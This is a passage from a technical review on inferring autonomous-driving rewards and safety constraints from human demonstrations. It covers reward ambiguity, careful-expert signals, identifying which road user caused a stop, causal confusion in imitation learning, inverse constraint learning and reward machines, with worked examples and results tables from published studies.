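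Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change, however small, in how the world responds to actions. Two rewards that fit the old environment equally well can then be as far apart as their measure allows. This is a worst case over all possible rewards. A designer can exclude the absurd reward in the example by ruling out positive rewards for collisions, but that means writing part of the safety rule by hand. The theorems also assume that the learner is given the driver's behavior in every state, so the absence of a lone dog from the demonstrations adds to the ambiguity they describe.

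Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that observations from several environments can narrow the possible rewards. For driving, this is a reason to record the same kinds of encounter on different streets, where the same action carries different risks.

### How careful people are

Besides braking to avoid hitting someone, drivers slow down a little near a school and more when a ball rolls into the road. Each time they slow down like this, they accept a delay for a small reduction in risk, which is evidence of how bad they think a collision would be.

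*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) tested this idea in a simulated four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes go in a random direction. In one version, the player can reduce this risk by choosing a level of carefulness, k. The move then goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−k), and each extra level adds the same penalty.

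A simplified calculation shows how a player's level of care reveals how bad they consider a slip. Going from level k to level k + 1 reduces the probability of a slip by 2^(−(k+1)), so the extra level is worthwhile only if a slip is more than 2^(k+1) times as bad as adding one level of care. A player who stops at level 3 therefore reveals that a slip is between 8 and 16 times as bad as adding a level, and one who stops at level 10 reveals that it is between 1,024 and 2,048 times as bad. Without the levels, both players would keep away from the edge, and their behavior would not reveal this difference.

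| Source of the demonstrations | Carefulness recorded | Amount of data | What the program inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert | No | 10,000 runs | Found the cliff and the goal but greatly understated the penalty for falling |
| Simulated expert | Yes, 14 levels | 100 runs | Recovered the severity of the penalty |
| Human player | Yes, by holding down a key | 10 games | Recovered the severity, with considerable variation between squares |

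The baseline without carefulness was a maximum entropy method that is guaranteed to find the right reward given unlimited data, but even 10,000 runs were far too few. This fits the braking example. When the true penalty is very large, a noisily rational expert practically never falls, so the program has no falls from which to estimate its size.

The experiment shows that a program can infer the missing information from a person's caution, but it made caution unusually easy to interpret. The program knew exactly how much each level of caution reduced the risk and what the player gave up for it. The human player was one of the two researchers, who knew how the game worked. The comparison also changed both the learning algorithm and the data, and Hanslope and Aitchison capped rewards at 1,000 in the 100 simulated runs, which may have influenced the size of the penalty. For more realistic tasks,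 they suggest using the speed of a person's actions as a sign of carefulness. For a car, that would mean inferring how bad a collision is from how much drivers slow down, which requires knowing what risk they thought they were reducing.

### Wrong models of the driver

Suppose a driver passes a child without slowing down because the driver believes the chance of a collision is one in a million. If slowing down carries a penalty of 1, the choice implies that the driver assigns a penalty below 1 million to hitting the child. A learner that assumes the chance is one in 10,000 would infer an upper limit of 10,000, which is 100 times too low.

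Skalse and Abate asked which errors of this kind are harmless. A wrong assumption about how noisy people's choices are only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, which leaves the car's decisions unchanged. (The constant does matter if an engineer has fixed one of the weights by hand, because the learned weights then change relative to the fixed one.) But they found that even a slight error about how actions affect the world, or about how much people discount the future, can lead to a reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one.

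Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a huge error in the reward, but their proof uses a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under an additional assumption, they show that the average squared error in the reward weights is at most 2/m times the error in the behavioural model, where m measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices changes as the weights move away from their best values. In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, including one test based on real people's play, small modelling errors did not cause large errors in the reward.

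This guarantee is weakest for severe penalties. In the braking example, m is about 0.006 if c can be as high as 6.09, so the multiplier 2/m is about 330. If c can be as high as 15, the multiplier is about 2.4 million. Once the model predicts braking almost every time, increasing c further hardly changes its predictions, so a mistake in c can no longer be corrected from the data. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say this is false in most real cases, and it is false for drivers who always brake.

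Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and measured how well a program could infer what they wanted. Treating a biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than keeping the program's initial beliefs. But when the program knew the bias, it learned more from many biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In their driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for learning from data, though the simulations started with a known bias and real drivers have several unknown ones.

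The learner can also be wrong about what the driver could do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case, this error pushes the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. For example, a deer may jump out so close to a car that the driver cannot stop in time. If the learner's list of alternatives includes stopping in time, the learner will treat the collision as evidence that the driver preferred hitting the deer to stopping.

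These errors are hard to catch afterwards. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and they consider blindly trusting the result particularly unacceptable in driving. Their check on risk tolerance could catch a car that accepts an 8% chance of hitting someone, but people have to supply the acceptable level of risk for comparison.

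### Staying cautious about what the data leave open

A car can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, instead of settling on one, and avoid actions that might be terrible under any of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for rewards that a designer writes by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A candidate reward is more likely to be the true one if it rates the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations highly compared with other behaviour. The method treats two rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in those situations as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

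In their main example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt, grass and the target it should reach. The robot is then sent into a world where 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava, because the designer never gave it a penalty. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that a penalty on lava would have made no difference in training, so the designer may have wanted one. It draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the trajectory ξ with the best worst case:

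ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w of w·f(ξ) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested features that agree only in training. Two sensors identify the terrain correctly there, but in the new world one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. The robot with inverse reward design heads for the target on which both sensors agree. The person and the dog pose the same problem. If their weights might be 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 0 and 3, the worst-case penalty for hitting a lone dog is 3, so the car stops and accepts a penalty of 2 for the delay.

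The method made the robot enter lava less often, even when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only the familiar terrain types, since the classifier could label lava as the target. A car whose perception software labels a deer as a bush would have the same problem. The experiments used small simulated grids and simulated designers.

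*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies similar caution to rewards learned from demonstrations. The less often a type of terrain appears in the demonstrations, the more uncertain its weight is, and the robot avoids terrain whose weight is highly uncertain. In the braking example, an ordinary fit with a penalty on large weights instead gives a weight of 0 to hitting a road user who never appears, as if the lack of evidence showed that hitting them was harmless.

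Caution of this kind still depends on the rewards the designer considers possible. The penalty c²/2, where c is the reward lost by hitting an unseen animal, corresponds to a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior gives a probability of about 98% that c is below 2. A car that guards against values of c up to 2 would stop for the animal if the delay reduced its reward by 1, but drive on if the delay reduced it by 3. To protect the animal reliably, the designer has to allow for much larger values of c from the start, and the recordings don't supply this judgement about harm either.

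The main objection is that a cautious car may stop for everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Most new things on a road are harmless, like an unfamiliar plastic bag, a cloud of steam or a new kind of road marking. If one of the plausible rewards penalises hitting any object, a car that plans for the worst case will treat driving into any of these as a serious collision.

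The outcome also depends on what the planner compares its options with. If the designer gives staying put a value of zero under every reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. This is sensible for a car at a kerb but dangerous in the middle of a motorway. In the grid tests, comparing options with typical behaviour from training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test worlds, and expect the best comparison to vary.

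They think the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) applies this idea to a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The program searches for scenes that would reveal the most about the intended reward, including rare ones, instead of leaving the designer to pick difficult scenes or draw them at random. It chooses from a set of development scenes, so it could ask about a lone dog only if that set included such a scene.

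## Finding which road user made the driver stop

A program can only learn how much drivers care about avoiding pedestrians or dogs if it knows which stops were for each. A recording shows the car's speed and the road users in view, but not which of them the driver was reacting to. A driver who brakes at a junction may be reacting to the person on the crosswalk, the van in front, the red light or all three.

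Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, proposed a way to find what made a driver stop without having people label the cause in the training data. They call an object risky if it influences what the driver does, even if no collision was likely, and they call the task of finding it "risk object identification".

### Erasing one road user at a time

Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict "Go" or "Stop" from about one second of a car's front-camera video. "Stop" also covers yielding and steering around something. Other software finds and tracks each vehicle and pedestrian in the video.

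When the driver has stopped, the program erases one road user from every frame, and the network predicts again, using the surrounding pixels to make up for the gap. The program repeats this for each road user and selects the one whose removal gives the highest probability of Go. For example, if that probability is 10% with everyone present, 12% without the parked car and 80% without the pedestrian, the program selects the pedestrian.

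This method imitates repeating the same moment on the same street with one person missing, an experiment nobody can run on a real driver. But the result comes from the network, so it is only as accurate as the network's predictions of what drivers do.

Li and colleagues also erased objects from Go scenes during training, to give the network more varied scenes. A driver who passes through a junction while people walk along the pavement would presumably have done the same with one fewer person there. They did not erase objects from Stop scenes, because they could have removed whatever made the driver stop. To avoid that, they would have needed to know the cause already, and the method is meant to find it.

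Even a known cause would not help, because the driver may have another reason to stop. In their example, a driver waits behind another car at a red light, and the annotators have marked the car in front as the cause. If the program erased that car and changed the label to Go, it would teach the network to drive through a red light.

This training method could have taught the network a new spurious correlation, that a gap in the picture means Go, because the program erased something from every Go scene with more than one object and from no Stop scene. Later results suggest that the network mostly did not learn this. A network that relied on gaps would predict Stop too often in ordinary video, where nothing is erased, but this kind of training made predictions more accurate in the follow-up study.

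### How often the method finds the pedestrian

Li and colleagues used the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which contains 104 hours of ordinary driving in 137 sessions. They trained their program on 100 sessions and tested it on the other 37. An answer counts as correct if the program's box around the road user and the annotators' box share at least half of the total area they cover together.

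| Why the driver stopped or swerved | Test frames | Correct at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 35.7% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 47.1% |
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 49.2% |
| Congestion | 99 | 92.9% |

In congestion, the cause is usually the large vehicle directly ahead. For pedestrians, the program was right in 30 of 84 frames, compared with 23 when it was trained without the erasures. Both results are far better than chance. Averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the program scored 27.0% for pedestrians, while picking an object at random scored 7.1%. But an engineer who used it to collect examples of drivers stopping for pedestrians would miss or mislabel most of them.

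The annotators may also have boxed the wrong road user, because they marked the closest object of the right category. If a driver turning left waited for the farther of two pedestrians, the correct answer would count as wrong.

Any method that removes one road user at a time has trouble with groups. If two people are crossing together, a careful driver would stop for either, so removing one should leave the prediction at Stop. Li and colleagues' network instead gave everyone in a group a high score. The researchers suspected that erasing one person also made the people nearby less clear to the network. When they painted each person out of the image more carefully, the scores fell. The lower scores are more accurate, but removing people one at a time then can't show that the group caused the stop.

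Removing several road users at once would solve this but take longer. The follow-up study reports about 0.15 seconds per removal, so testing all 1,023 combinations in a scene with ten road users would take about two and a half minutes. That is too slow for a moving car but possible for labelling recordings.

The method also assumes that a vehicle or a pedestrian caused the stop. If a driver stops for a dog while someone stands on the pavement, the program has to attribute the stop to the person or a vehicle. The stop is then not counted as evidence about animals, and it may be counted as evidence about pedestrians.

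### DROID and later work

The follow-up, *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), gave the network more information: nearly seven seconds of video, estimated distances, lane markings, traffic lights and the driver's likely route. The network also predicts how the scene will develop. With erasures during training, it predicted Go or Stop correctly in 92.6% of test frames, up from 86.2% without them. Always answering Go would have been correct in about 77%.

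Finding the cause remained much harder. A single DROID network handled all four situations. The 2020 study had trained a separate network for each, which gave each network a strong hint about the kind of cause. At the 0.5 threshold, DROID found the crossing vehicle in 37.0% of cases and the crossing pedestrian in 15.5% (13 of 84). Erasures during training helped with vehicles but not with pedestrians. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the software detected about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian in the training data, so the network mostly learned how drivers respond to vehicles. They suggest balancing the categories when choosing what to erase.

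They also compared removal with a method that takes less computation, which selects the road user that gets the most attention from the network. Removal did better for parked vehicles, at 35.3% against 22.1%. For pedestrians, the figures were 15.5% and 13.1%, a difference of two frames.

Work from 2026 has improved the overall results more than the results for pedestrians. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) introduced RAID, a dataset of 4,691 clips from the San Francisco Bay Area covering ten kinds of risk, including jaywalking. Annotators imagined themselves as the driver and marked the road user that influenced them most, which is closer to identifying who made the driver stop than marking the nearest road user would be. The method again removes one object at a time, and the candidates now include bicycles, traffic lights and stop signs, but still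 no animals.

On the older Honda data, this method averaged 40.4% over the four situations and ten overlap thresholds, compared with 32.8% for DROID. For crossing pedestrians it scored 18.2%, slightly below the 19.9% that Agarwal and colleagues got with their own version of the 2020 method. The table shows results for the new clips on the same measure.

| Method | Crossing pedestrian | Jaywalking | Crossing vehicle | Congestion |
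|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.9% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Removal | 15.6% | 3.4% | 31.1% | 27.4% |
| Removal, with the driver's manoeuvre | 13.9% | 16.1% | 36.1% | 54.6% |

The method found jaywalkers much more often when it took into account whether the driver meant to turn or go straight. The simpler version, which left this out, found them less often than chance. Including the driver's intention did not help with people at crossings.

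Agarwal and colleagues also estimate whether each pedestrian is looking at the car, since a person who has seen it poses less risk. They average the removal score with the probability that the person is not looking. If both run from 0 to 1, a pedestrian who certainly caused the stop and is looking at the car gets 0.5, the same score as a bystander who had no effect on the driver and is looking away. The combined score therefore no longer identifies the cause of the stop, though it may be useful for warnings.

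*RiskWorld* (2026) predicts how each object's position relative to the car will change and uses that to score the object's risk. In simulation it reached 63.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed risks and false alarms, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Rare behaviour and road users who are mostly hidden from view remain open problems.

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of over 200 dashcam videos showing hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke and blowing plastic bags. A program has to determine when the driver reacted, which object was the hazard and what kind of object it was. Most reactions have three possible hazards in view, so the task tests whether a program can find the cause. The paper's simple baseline picks the object closest to the centre of the image. The videos are for testing only, so a network would have to learn from other data how drivers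 respond to a kangaroo. A 2025 workshop, *2COOOL*, continued the work.

### When a model copies the wrong cue

A Go/Stop network may predict a stop correctly without using the pedestrian. DROID's seven seconds of video can show the car slowing down, and a slowing car is likely to stop. If the network relies on the slowing, erasing the pedestrian hardly changes its prediction.

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that copy a driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets images of only the road. The first model can match the recordings by braking whenever the light is on, but it fails on the road because the light stays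 off until the car brakes. The second has to rely on the pedestrian, so it drives better even though it has less information.

They also cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38, with wide variation between runs). Past positions show what the driver was already doing, and continuing to do it is usually right, but not when a child steps into the road.

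De Haan and colleagues address this problem by training one network to drive with many different subsets of its inputs, then finding out which subset contains the true causes. They can do this by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. They can also let the network drive with each subset and compare the rewards it earns, but that requires a reward function that someone already trusts.

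Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related failure in the CARLA simulator, which they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light stays still in nearly every recorded frame. A model that receives the car's speed as input can therefore learn to keep a stationary car still, and it has trouble starting again when the light changes. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues for when to move or stop.

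If one misleading input is hidden, a model may start relying on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, a model copied its last speed command. When the researchers withheld the command, it relied on the measured speed instead. For cars, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a separate branch that plans from the surroundings without using the car's own speed, and reports less reliance on that speed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless an expert corrects the model while it runs, which is expensive.

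Removing objects can also test a driving model directly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a reason, such as a pedestrian entering a crosswalk, before they output a trajectory. For three of these models, the researchers erased the object named in the reason, along with its shadows and reflections, from real camera images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectories did not always match them.

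Even in unedited scenes, the trajectory from one model, Alpamayo-1.5, went to the side named in its output in only 71 of 155 cases, while AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202. So a model output that gives a pedestrian as the reason for slowing is weak evidence that the pedestrian is the cause. Removing the pedestrian from the scene and checking whether the trajectory changes is a better test.

### RedLight-VLA

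Braking and restarting are rare in driving recordings, so a model can do both badly and still have a low average error. In the data used for *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest in about 2.8%. *RedLight-VLA* makes two changes to the training of a model that copies drivers.

One change gives more weight to examples in which the human driver is about to brake or accelerate. Events treated as rare include braking harder than 3 metres per second squared and slowing by more than 30%. An example can count up to 15 times as much as an ordinary one. If every hard-braking frame received that maximum and all other frames counted once, hard braking would rise from 1.5% of the total weight to about 19%. The program then rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the overall size of the training error unchanged.

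The other change makes the model represent the reason for some stops. Sudhakar and colleagues added three slots to the model's internal data and trained the model to predict the traffic light's colour and the stop line's position from them. Existing perception software produces the labels, so nobody has to add them by hand.

| Measure | Original model | Light and stop-line training only | Both changes |
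|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to cross the line when the driver stayed behind it at a red light | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Plans to stop at a green light when the driver went | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |
| Average position error over 3 seconds, near lights or stop lines | 0.274 m | 0.255 m | 0.247 m |
| Average position error over 3 seconds, elsewhere | 0.268 m | 0.252 m | 0.241 m |

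The model stopped more accurately but also made more unnecessary stops at green lights, so the changes did not solve the inertia problem. It did predict the driver's path better when the driver was about to accelerate. Every test compared the model's plan with a recording, and Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error, so the half-point fall in red-light errors may not be reliable.

The extra slots give more weight during training to a stop for a pedestrian, but also to a similar stop for a queue, so they don't identify which stops were for pedestrians. At junctions with lights, people mostly cross while cars have a red light, so the model could fit many of these stops from the light alone. It would then have learned little about people who cross while the car has a green light.

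### What carries over to a learned reward

The brake-light problem largely disappears when a program learns a reward by comparing possible trajectories from the same moment. Suppose the reward includes a feature b, which is 1 if the brake light is already on, with weight v. Every candidate trajectory starts with the same light, so the same amount, vb, is added to every reward and cancels out:

exp(w·f(τᵢ) + vb) / Σⱼ exp(w·f(τⱼ) + vb) = exp(w·f(τᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·f(τⱼ))

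Neither the light nor the car's current speed can make stopping score better than driving on, and nothing in the data would lead the program to change v. A penalty on delay also favors starting again once the car has stopped, which copying an action does not.

This protection has limits. A neural network reward can combine the light with the candidate's braking, so braking scores well only when the light is on. DriveIRL's reward includes a feature for how smoothly a plan continues the last second of driving, and the smoothest plan for a stationary car is to stay still.

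Reward learning is also fully subject to confusion between possible causes in the scene. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks. They then trained robots on the learned rewards and on the true ones.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
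|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the learned reward increased as the spoon moved further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. A robot that copied the examples would probably not have moved the spoon there. In this respect, a learned reward can be more dangerous than copied actions, because a robot that maximises a reward searches for whatever scores highest, even where the reward is wrong.

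Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs improved the results considerably in the reaching task. A driving reward needs a feature for dogs if it is to protect a lone dog, but each added feature is another input that the program can wrongly treat as a cause.

RedLight-VLA gives extra weight to rare braking. The same weighting could be used when learning a reward, but it would not measure how bad a collision is. In the earlier braking example, ten encounters with a pedestrian gave a learned penalty of 2.24. Counting each encounter 15 times would raise the penalty to about 4.5, even though the drivers' behavior had not changed.

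Removing a road user from a scene may be more useful for checking a reward than for explaining why a driver stopped. An engineer could take the scene of the person with two dogs, erase the person and see whether the reward still favours stopping. Only the person-or-dog and any-object rewards would, and replacing the dogs with a plastic bag would distinguish those two. These tests don't require footage of a lone dog, but a person still has to decide whether the car should stop for one.

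## Turning observed stops into a rule

Once an engineer knows that a driver stopped for the person on the crossing, they still have to express the stop in a form a planner can use. They can encode it as a penalty that the planner weighs against delay, a constraint that forbids driving close to the person regardless of delay, or a rule that the car must first stop, then wait until the person has crossed, and then go.

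A large enough gain outweighs any penalty. Suppose a program learns a penalty of 3 for driving close to a pedestrian, and the delay from stopping has a penalty of 1, so the car stops. A delivery company then uses the same pedestrian penalty but raises the delay penalty to 5 because it values time more, so its vans drive on. A constraint against driving close to pedestrians, learned from the same stops, would still make the vans stop.

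Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A change in the reward, or in how the world responds to actions, can cancel a learned penalty, but a learned constraint still protects against the dangerous situations that the old and new settings share. However, constraints need more data. In their analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to each further step into the future. If γ is 0.99, that factor is 10,000.

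### Inferring what the driver was not allowed to do

Inverse constraint learning means inferring constraints from demonstrations. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) consider a ban on hitting pedestrians a more natural way to describe safe driving than a penalty for hitting them.

Their program starts with a known reward for progress, such as a deduction for delay. It then looks for trajectories that would have scored well but that no driver took. If a driver could have saved time by driving on and did not, something must have ruled that out. The program selects the constraint that explains the most of these missing trajectories:

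C* = argmax over C of P(Ξ_C), provided that no demonstration is in Ξ_C

Here Ξ_C is the set of trajectories that constraint C forbids, and P is their total probability under the maximum entropy formula before C is added.

In a small example, a pedestrian is on the crossing and the car has four options.

| Option | Reward for progress | Probability without a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on, half a metre from the person | 0 | 64.4% |
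| Steer around the person, two metres away | −1 | 23.7% |
| Stop until the person has crossed | −2 | 8.7% |
| Stop, then wait longer than necessary | −3 | 3.2% |

Every recorded driver chose the third option, which the progress reward alone makes unlikely. The program compares the candidate constraints on its list.

| Candidate constraint | Probability it rules out | Predicted chance of the third option |
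|---|---|---|
| No unnecessary waiting | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| No driving within one metre of a person | 64.4% | 24.5% |
| No driving within three metres of a person | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| No stopping on the road | not allowed, because drivers stopped | – |

The program picks the three-metre rule, then repeats the search among the remaining options. Only the unnecessary wait is left to explain, so the program would forbid that too. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce the mismatch between predicted and recorded behaviour, measured by KL divergence, by less than a threshold. They preferred a threshold of 0.1, and here the reduction would be 0.31. Drivers avoid the extra wait because it gains them nothing, but the program treats it as forbidden. If the program measured waiting in seconds, the new constraint could forbid waiting long enough for a slow walker to cross.

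Scobee and Sastry point out that a program free to choose any constraint would forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. They therefore limit the candidates to single states, actions and features, and add them one at a time. In a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the program found the constraints that mattered but missed a ban on one diagonal move. That move led away from the goal, so it would have been rare even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the room, but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

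In one way, this method handles the person with the dogs worse than a penalty on large weights does, because it can ignore the dogs entirely. If the two always appear together, "keep away from people" and "keep away from dogs" rule out the same trajectories. Once the program adds one constraint, the other explains nothing more, so the program leaves it out. The penalty at least gave the dogs half of the total weight. If the recordings also show people without dogs, the constraint about people explains more, so the program adds only that one, and a dog on its own gets no protection.

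### The learned constraint depends on the brakes

A driver who avoids hitting a pedestrian also avoids every situation in which it is too late to stop. Recordings of safe driving contain neither collisions nor these situations, so a program that learns from the recordings cannot distinguish between the two. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set of all states from which failure is inevitable.

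Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane and there is no room to swerve. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being closer than 10 metres at that speed. A loaded van that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres from the same speed. If the van used the car's constraint, it could be 15 metres away without breaking the rule and still be unable to stop in time. The car would have the same problem in rain, because a wet road lengthens its stopping distance.

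The larger set is useful if the vehicle stays the same, because the planner no longer has to work out the braking distance. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains control barrier functions from learned constraints. A controller can use these functions to reject actions that lead towards an unsafe state. The paper builds on a version of the method that learns one constraint from experts pursuing several goals. What drivers avoid on every kind of trip is more likely to be forbidden than what they avoid on only one kind.

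### How a wrong reward for progress produces a wrong constraint

Several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same driving, so these methods take the reward as given. As Yue and colleagues explain, if an action would earn more reward than the expert's and the expert never takes it, the action must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done better. Any mistake in the supplied reward therefore carries over into the inferred constraint.

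If the reward counts only travel time and not comfort, the program may learn a constraint that makes the car more dangerous. Driving at full speed and braking hard at the last moment would save a second at every junction, but drivers brake gently because their passengers dislike hard braking. Under this reward, gentle braking only loses time, so the program may infer that braking harder than 3 metres per second squared is forbidden. If a child runs into the road, a car obeying that limit at 10 metres per second needs about 17 metres to stop, instead of the 6 it would need if it braked at 8 metres per second squared.

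The method can also miss a real constraint if engineers first learn the reward from the same crossings. That reward already penalises driving close to people, so stopping scores best, no better-scoring trajectory is missing from the recordings, and the program infers no constraint. Pedestrians are then protected only by a penalty, which a later change in the reward can outweigh. Scobee and Sastry avoided this in the experiment with the volunteers by learning the reward from people walking through the room before the obstacle was there. The equivalent for a car would be to learn the reward for progress from driving on roads where nobody is crossing.

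### Tests with driving data

Even simple constraints have been hard to recover. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) builds a test from recordings of German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. One version has a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and the other requires a distance of at least 20 metres from other vehicles. Nobody knows which constraints the recorded drivers were following, so Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to obey these two and used those drivers as the experts. The surrounding traffic follows the recordings.

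The table shows how often the resulting cars broke each constraint, and the average reward they collected before breaking one.

| Method | Broke speed limit | Broke distance limit | Reward, speed test | Reward, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Maximum entropy with uncertainty | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |

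The adversarial method broke the fewest constraints but drove badly. Liu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, keeps a range of possible constraints instead of a single estimate. It still broke the distance limit in almost a third of runs, even though the limit is a single number and the car can measure the distance. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards on the same two tests. A rule for pedestrians would be harder to learn, since it depends on where the person is, where they are going and whether they have priority.

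Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, report no violations of a constraint learned from drone recordings of traffic. They write six constraints by hand, including a top speed of 13.9 metres per second and a 10-metre gap behind the vehicle in front, and learn a seventh to cover obstacles and human habits. The learned function φ scores each small movement of the car, and the planner may use only movements that score 0.05 or less.

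A violation means a score above 0.05 on φ, the learned constraint, so the result shows that the planner satisfies φ, not that φ describes safe driving. The published training formula also treats a term that depends on φ as a constant. Taken literally, the formula is best fit by φ = 0 everywhere, which no car could violate. None of the six hand-written constraints concerns pedestrians.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) relaxes the constraint by combining reward and safety in a single value for each action, so the learner balances caution against high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. That may suit tasks where a small violation does little harm, but near a crossing it brings back the trade-off that the constraint was supposed to remove. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe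 Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) demonstrates a learned collision constraint, but for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

### Why waiting needs memory

Suppose a car has stopped for a pedestrian at a crossing beside a parked van, and its cameras now show an empty road. The car should go if the pedestrian has just reached the far pavement, but wait if the pedestrian has stepped back behind the van and is about to try again. A reward or constraint that depends only on the current camera view has to treat both cases alike, because they differ in what happened a few seconds earlier.

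Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express the rule:

G(p → (¬e U c))

G means "always", U means "until", p means a person is on the crossing, e means the car enters it, and c means the person reaches either pavement. The formula means that whenever a person is on the crossing, the car must not enter until that person has reached a pavement. A planner can use it as a constraint on the whole trajectory.

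A reward machine does the same for rewards. It is a small table of memory states (two are enough here) and the events that switch between them, and the reward depends on both the current memory state and the event.

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to go | Car moves forward | Free to go | +1 |
| Free to go | Person steps onto the crossing | Yielding | 0 |
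| Yielding | Car waits | Yielding | 0 |
| Yielding | Car enters the crossing | Yielding | −100 |
| Yielding | Person reaches either pavement | Free to go | 0 |

When the pedestrian disappears behind the van, the machine stays in the yielding state, so entering the crossing still loses 100 points. The planner combines the machine's memory state with the road situation into one larger state. The reward then depends only on the current combined state, and inverse reinforcement learning can estimate the −100 like any other weight.

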